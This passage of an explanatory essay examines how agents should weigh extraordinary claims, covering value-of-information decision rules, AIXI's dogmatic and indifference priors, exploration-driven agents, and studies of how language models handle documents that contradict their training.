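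The rule also fails against claims that nobody can check. If an audit catches a liar only with probability r, the agent needs q × r to be at least g/(g + f). If r is below g/(g + f), even auditing every claim isn't enough. For a man who says he has magic powers from outside the universe, r may be close to zero.

### What the rule still needs

The rule needs a prior for every claim. An agent that gives the device a prior of one in 10,000 would pay up to $980,000 for a single test, while one that gives it a prior of one in a million would accept the test only if it was free. The naturalist and the Catholic who disagreed about a healing miracle would also disagree about whether to pay for an investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the priors, and says that subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require the prior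 to be free from bias.

A supposedly neutral prior can be a bad one. Dale describes a paternity case in which an expert witness started with a 50% probability that the defendant was the father, which she called neutral, and arrived at 96.55% after a blood test. The defence pointed out that she would have reached the same result if the defendant had been in another country when the child was conceived. Her figures imply a likelihood ratio of 28. If the probability of paternity had been one in 1,000 based on the other evidence, the blood test would have raised it to less than 3%.

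The error model matters just as much. Small changes in the test's error rate can alter the decision, and a single test of the device becomes worthless if it passes 1% of fakes instead of 0.1%. Faults shared between tests matter too. Suppose one in ten of the fakes that pass does so because of a fault in the testing equipment that would let it pass again. After two passes, the device is then about 9% likely to work, not 91%. An agent that ignored this fault would be far too confident in the device, but if no more tests are possible, it should adopt the device at either probability. With a loss ratio of one tenth instead of one in 1,000, ignoring the fault would have led to the wrong decision.

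The rule also fails when the stakes can grow without limit. Each doubling of the promised benefit reduces the evidence needed for action by one bit. If the inventor says that the device is worth $10²⁰ and the agent keeps the same prior, adopting it untested has an expected gain of about a quadrillion dollars. The agent would adopt the device even after a failed test, so a single test is worth nothing, and a longer series could never be worth more than the $10 million it might save. Likewise, if the stranger in Pascal's mugging promises enough, the agent pays him, and no investigation is worth more than the five dollars it might save. If the agent's expected utilities are undefined, as in de Blanc's theorem, the value of information is undefined too, since it is the difference between two of them. Bounding the utility function or penalising the prior would fix this, with the drawbacks already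 described, but the rule itself provides neither.

Claimants can also exhaust the investigator's budget with claims that each look reasonable. An agent with $1 million can run 50 tests at $20,000 each. If 1,000 inventors arrive, it has to choose among them. If it chooses the devices with the highest promised value, it will first test those whose inventors exaggerate most, and exaggerating costs the inventors nothing.

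A fee would help deter fraud. If a device that passes earns its inventor $1 million, an inventor who knows his device is a fake and has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing expects to gain $1,000. A $2,000 fee makes the attempt a bad bet for him, but not for the inventor of a real device, who expects to gain $990,000. It would also stop somebody from submitting the same fake a thousand times in the hope that it passes by luck. People who sincerely believe in devices that don't work would still pay, and a poor inventor with a real one might not be able to.

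Deciding which tests to run also takes time. With ten possible tests and two results for each, an agent planning its next five tests has 3.2 million possible sequences of tests and results to consider, and it can't spend a day calculating whether a one-minute test is worthwhile. It would need a quicker rule for deciding how long to deliberate, and that rule would also take time to apply and sometimes be wrong. Some tests are dangerous as well as expensive, which is a particular problem for an agent that has to learn by trying things.

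The decision rule can replace one part of the maxim, the word "requires", which leaves open what the evidence is required for. A programmer can instead use the loss ratio, the cost of each test and a calculation of when to stop. But someone still has to turn "extraordinary" into a prior probability, and the rule cannot produce one. In the device example, the $89,000, the three passes and the decision to adopt all depend on a prior of one in 100,000, which somebody had to supply before the calculation began.

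## Can an agent learn the rule from experience?

The commenter who defended the maxim in the LessWrong thread proposed that if nobody can write down a prior for every claim, an agent might still learn from its mistakes which claims to doubt. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions and comes to prefer those that bring rewards over those that bring penalties. The commenter expected an ordinary reinforcement learner to discover that it should investigate extraordinary claims, because liars will exploit an agent that never does. The other commenter asked whether such an agent would also learn to take small, frequent gains that carry a slight risk of a huge loss.

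### Pennies and steamrollers

The proposal works well for claims that an agent encounters often and where mistakes do little harm. Suppose one in five offers from online sellers is a fraud that costs $50. After accepting 100 offers, the agent has lost about $1,000, and its estimate of the fraud rate is typically within about four percentage points of the truth. It can also learn separate rates for different kinds of seller.

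Now suppose that picking up a penny carries a one-in-a-million risk of an accident that costs $1 million. Each penny loses the agent 99 cents on average. But after 1,000 pennies, 99.9% of agents have had no accident and have only made money. A learner that judges an action by its past rewards will keep picking up pennies. If the accident destroys the agent, no agent learns from its own experience that it should have stopped.

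The same commenter pointed out that the mugger's victim is an extreme case of someone who won't pick up pennies in front of a steamroller. Both give up a small, sure gain to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. An agent that refuses 1,000 muggers and keeps its five dollars each time also sees no disaster. That result is only 1.001 times as probable if all muggers lie as if one in a million tells the truth, so it gives about a thousandth of a bit of evidence that they all lie. An agent that learns from such experience to ignore muggers could therefore learn to ignore steamrollers in the same way.

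The defender of the maxim answered that the agent's utility function determines where to draw the line. This answer is incomplete, because a utility function specifies how bad an accident is but not how probable it is. Another participant thought it much easier to design a system whose probabilities are accurate within a narrow range than across a wide one. Experience mostly helps with the narrow range. After a thousand trials, an agent can easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk, but not a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

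An agent also gets no feedback on the claims it rejects. If its first three offers are all frauds, which happens to one agent in 125 at the rate above, it may refuse every later offer and never find out that most sellers are honest. To correct this, it has to accept some offers that look bad, and deciding how often to do so is the problem of *exploration*.

### AIXI

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, shows how much of the difficulty remains even with unlimited computing power. At each step it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are roughly all computable environments, meaning programs that give the probabilities of observations and rewards after any sequence of actions. Like Solomonoff's prior, it gives shorter programs more weight. The weighted average of the programs' predictions is called a universal mixture, written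 ξ.

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action after any history. Its value is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward at every step has a value of 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ. Because it plans ahead, it will give up some reward to run a test whose result it expects to use. Because its rewards are bounded, no mugger's offer can be worth more than 1 to it.

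In Solomonoff prediction, a bad choice of universal machine does only limited harm. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that there is no such limit for AIXI. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but in general not the results of those it avoids.

### A fear that the agent never tests

Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Choose any computable policy, however foolish, such as "refuse every offer without listening". Then imagine an environment called "hell", which behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. For any small number ε, the new prior is:

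ξ′ = (1/2) × hell + (ε/2) × ξ

This prior is still universal, because it gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows the policy, hell and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The likelihood ratio is 1 at every step, so the odds stay at 1 to ε in favour of hell. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives hell a probability of about 99% however long it follows the policy.

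Departing from the policy earns the agent nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so the value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. Following the policy has the same value as under ξ, so the agent follows it whenever that value is above 0.01. For example, it would keep following a policy that earns 2% of the maximum reward for life, even when a single departure might have earned it 100%.

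Unlike Kipping and Wright's dogmatic experimenters, this agent could change its mind. Its prior favours hell by less than seven bits, and one departure that brought any reward would rule out hell completely. Good's theorem doesn't help, because it applies to evidence that can be gathered without losing reward, and the agent expects to lose all further reward if it runs this test. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a later version of the proof in which every environment has a copy with a hell attached, and the prior gives the copy much more weight than the original.

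Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The prior's universal machine scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before the environment receives them. The agent's choice of actions then doesn't affect what it expects, so every policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that universality alone doesn't rule out the bad machines, and they know of no accepted definition of a natural machine. A defender of AIXI can still say that nobody would choose these machines. The one behind the indifference prior has no program shorter than m bits, and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. The dogmatic prior is more worrying for the learning proposal, because milder versions of it seem quite ordinary. Someone convinced that strangers are dangerous, and who therefore never talks to one, has the same problem.

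### Agents that try everything

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling* as a way to reduce this problem. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, it would pick an environment other than hell about once in 100 draws, and might then depart from the policy and discover its mistake.

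Another method, BayesExp, adds bursts of exploration to AIXI whenever the agent expects to learn enough from them. In their paper on computability, Leike and Hutter give a version that a computer can approximate in the same limited way as it can Solomonoff's predictions.

These agents are *asymptotically optimal*. In the strong sense, this means that in every computable environment, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from its present position shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the weak sense, which Thompson sampling and BayesExp achieve, the average gap shrinks to zero. Both senses compare the agent only with what is possible from its present position, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit still counts as optimal.

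In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything if the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent will follow every computable policy from it, for any fixed number of steps, infinitely often.

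To see why, suppose the agent presses a red button ten times and then never again. Consider a world identical to the real one except that an eleventh press would bring maximum reward forever. The agent has no evidence against this world, because it has never pressed the button eleven times. In that world, pressing would be worth 1 whenever the button is within reach, and the agent keeps getting less than that. The gap never closes, although the definition requires it to close in every computable world. So to meet the definition, the agent must press again, and the same argument applies after the eleventh press and every later one.

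Now suppose that the agent often has access to a course of action that would destroy it with a probability of at least one in 1,000. It will take that course again and again. Its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is at most about one in 22,000. With probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed unless such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" if they do stop, because an advanced agent that can no longer reach anything dangerous must have lost most of its ability to act. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

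Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this conclusion by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. That assumption fails in the steamroller case. The theorem applies only over unlimited time. An agent that will run for a year doesn't have to press every button, but then its designer can't rely on asymptotic optimality.

The worlds in the proof correspond to extraordinary claims that nobody has made. No evidence supports the claim "The next press will bring endless happiness", but an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing it. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

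### When to stop trying

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and with a reasonable prior it can stop exploring at a sensible point. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two levers. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to the second lever never giving a reward. The agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's.

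At the start there is a 25% chance that the second lever already pays, and one pull is worth trying because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent pulls the lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay becomes 102/103. Another pull would forgo one payment of 1/2, and even if the agent could collect the maximum forever in every case where the lever pays, its expected value would be only about 0.455. The agent therefore goes back to the first lever and never tries the second again.

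If the second lever starts giving reward at step 5,000, the agent will keep getting half of what it could have had and never find out. Cohen and colleagues still think it can be reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that don't stop. But this depends on the prior. If the agent had given more weight to late starting dates, it would have tried the second lever again, and it can't check that weight in advance from the levers alone.

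They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose its next actions when it expects to learn a lot. When the mentor isn't choosing, Mentee maximises expected reward. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior includes the mentor's actual policy and that Mentee gives little weight to rewards in the very distant future.

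Relying on a mentor is a reasonable way to handle steamrollers, since a mentor who has heard of them will not walk in front of one. It is less useful for defining "extraordinary", because the mentor has to decide which claims deserve a test. A mentor in Laplace's youth might have dismissed every report of stones falling from the sky, and Mentee could have done the same and still matched its mentor's performance.

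Cohen and colleagues also list simulation as an existing approach, such as for agents learning to drive. A simulated steamroller does no damage, so the agent can encounter it thousands of times. But the programmer has to decide how often steamrollers appear in the simulation, and that frequency becomes part of the agent's prior.

### Language models and false documents

Language models learn from other people's experience instead, by training on enormous amounts of text. They learn something like a prior for each claim without being given one explicitly, and researchers can test it by showing a model a document that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. Many chatbots also routinely search for documents and use them to answer. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), research from 2021 found that models often kept to memorised facts when a passage contradicted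 them.

By 2024 models had become much more likely to follow the document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names. They altered the answer in an accompanying document, with changes that ranged from slight to absurd. For example, they multiplied some numbers by ten and gave some people comical names.

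| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

In these conflicts, a model's acceptance of a document was weak evidence that the document was right. GPT-4o was about 1.5 times as likely to follow a right document as a wrong one, so its acceptance provided about half a bit of evidence. Claude Opus's acceptance provided about one and a half bits. Newer models have long since replaced these, and the test contained far more errors than ordinary documents do.

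Two of the study's trends are consistent with the maxim. The models were less likely to follow a document when its answer was further from the truth, and when they had given their own answer a higher probability. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that probability, their preference for the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

These were only averages. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg. The model accepted a document that said 45 mg and rejected one that said 300 mg, as a sceptic might hope. But it also rejected 12 mg, which was closer to its own answer than 45 mg was.

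Wu and colleagues improved the results with a simple method. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for documents' general tendency to raise confidence, and used the answer with the higher adjusted confidence. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer from 2.1% to 8.5%.

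Later studies suggest the models had not learned a single rule. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on passages that contradicted their knowledge, some more plausible than others. When the task was to answer from memory, the less plausible passages misled the models less. The models' own knowledge still interfered when the task was to rely on the passage alone.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that when a document contradicts a model's training, the way the question is set up determines which factors affect the model's answer. If the model sees the document and then answers, the result depends mainly on how coherent and assertive the document is. If the model gives its own answer before seeing the document, the result depends on how often and how firmly its training taught it the fact. An instruction such as "based on this document" can override both. Stating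 an answer first would make no difference to an agent that follows Bayes' theorem, because it adds no evidence about the claim.

### True news that sounded false

Models can also reject surprising claims that are true. In January 2026 the United States launched a military raid in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that when someone asked ChatGPT about this hours later, it answered, "That didn't happen," and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela and that Maduro had not been captured.

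The magazine *Wired* had asked the free versions of several chatbots the same question that morning, as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that the search tool Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, and *Wired* called its answer expected behaviour for this reason. But the cutoff only explains why the model had no record of the raid, not why it denied that there had been one. Data that end in 2024 would contain no report of a raid in 2026 whether or not it took place, so the missing report has a likelihood ratio of 1. Such raids are rare and people sometimes ask about things that never happened, which justified some doubt but not certainty.

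The right response was to check, which would have taken a few seconds. Chatbots can search the web, but they don't always do so. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that if the cutoff were the real limit, the answers would have been out of date every time, and its Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that they were not always out of date. For this question, the benefit of a search far outweighed the effort, so a rule based on the value of information would have led to one. This was a single episode, so it doesn't show how often chatbots make the mistake.

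### A prior for each source

A model that trusts documents less would do better on ClashEval but worse on breaking news. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that every fixed rule has this problem. They score a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A fixed rule's average score then changes linearly with the share of documents that are right. Suppose a rule scores 70 out of 100 with right documents and −65 with wrong ones. It will average about 63 if 95% of the documents are right, but 2.5 if only half are. A system that knows the share can change its behaviour to suit the collection.

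They tested this by asking the same questions with different sets of facts from the Wikidata database, some of which they had altered to give a wrong answer. They used two open models, Qwen3.5-35B and the older Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. On questions that the models answered correctly without help, wrong facts reduced Qwen's success rate to 8.2% and Llama's to 12.0%. Llama usually declined to answer in these cases, and gave a wrong answer only 20% of the time.

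One of the methods tested measures how much the supplied facts change the model's expected answer, and relies on those facts more heavily when the change is large. A programmer asked to define "extraordinary" might first try roughly this measure of surprise. The number was higher on average when the facts were wrong. But among the wrong sets of facts, it averaged nearly the same whether Llama's own answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367). Measuring how much two sources disagree isn't enough to determine which one to believe. On the questions that Llama could answer by itself, this method turned most of its refusals into errors and was wrong 70% of the time.

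Pham Van and Tran's own system prompts the model in six separate runs to write notes from its own knowledge, and gives more weight to statements that recur. It then combines these notes with the supplied facts and answers only if the best answer has a probability above one half. With the same wrong facts, Qwen's success rate on questions it could answer by itself rose from 8.2% to 67.0%, and Llama's rose from 12.0% to 32.2%. The system did not improve results on questions where the model lacked the knowledge, as their theory predicts.

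The user must also give the system a number π, the probability that an answer from the supplied facts is right. Results were best when π was set to the true share of correct answers, which the researchers knew because they had altered the facts themselves. An agent outside the experiment could estimate π by checking a sample of its documents. This kind of learning works because the agent can check many documents and survive the mistakes it finds. But the estimate applies only to documents like those in the sample, so checking a thousand entries about film directors would be a poor guide to whether a stranger comes from outside the universe, as he says.
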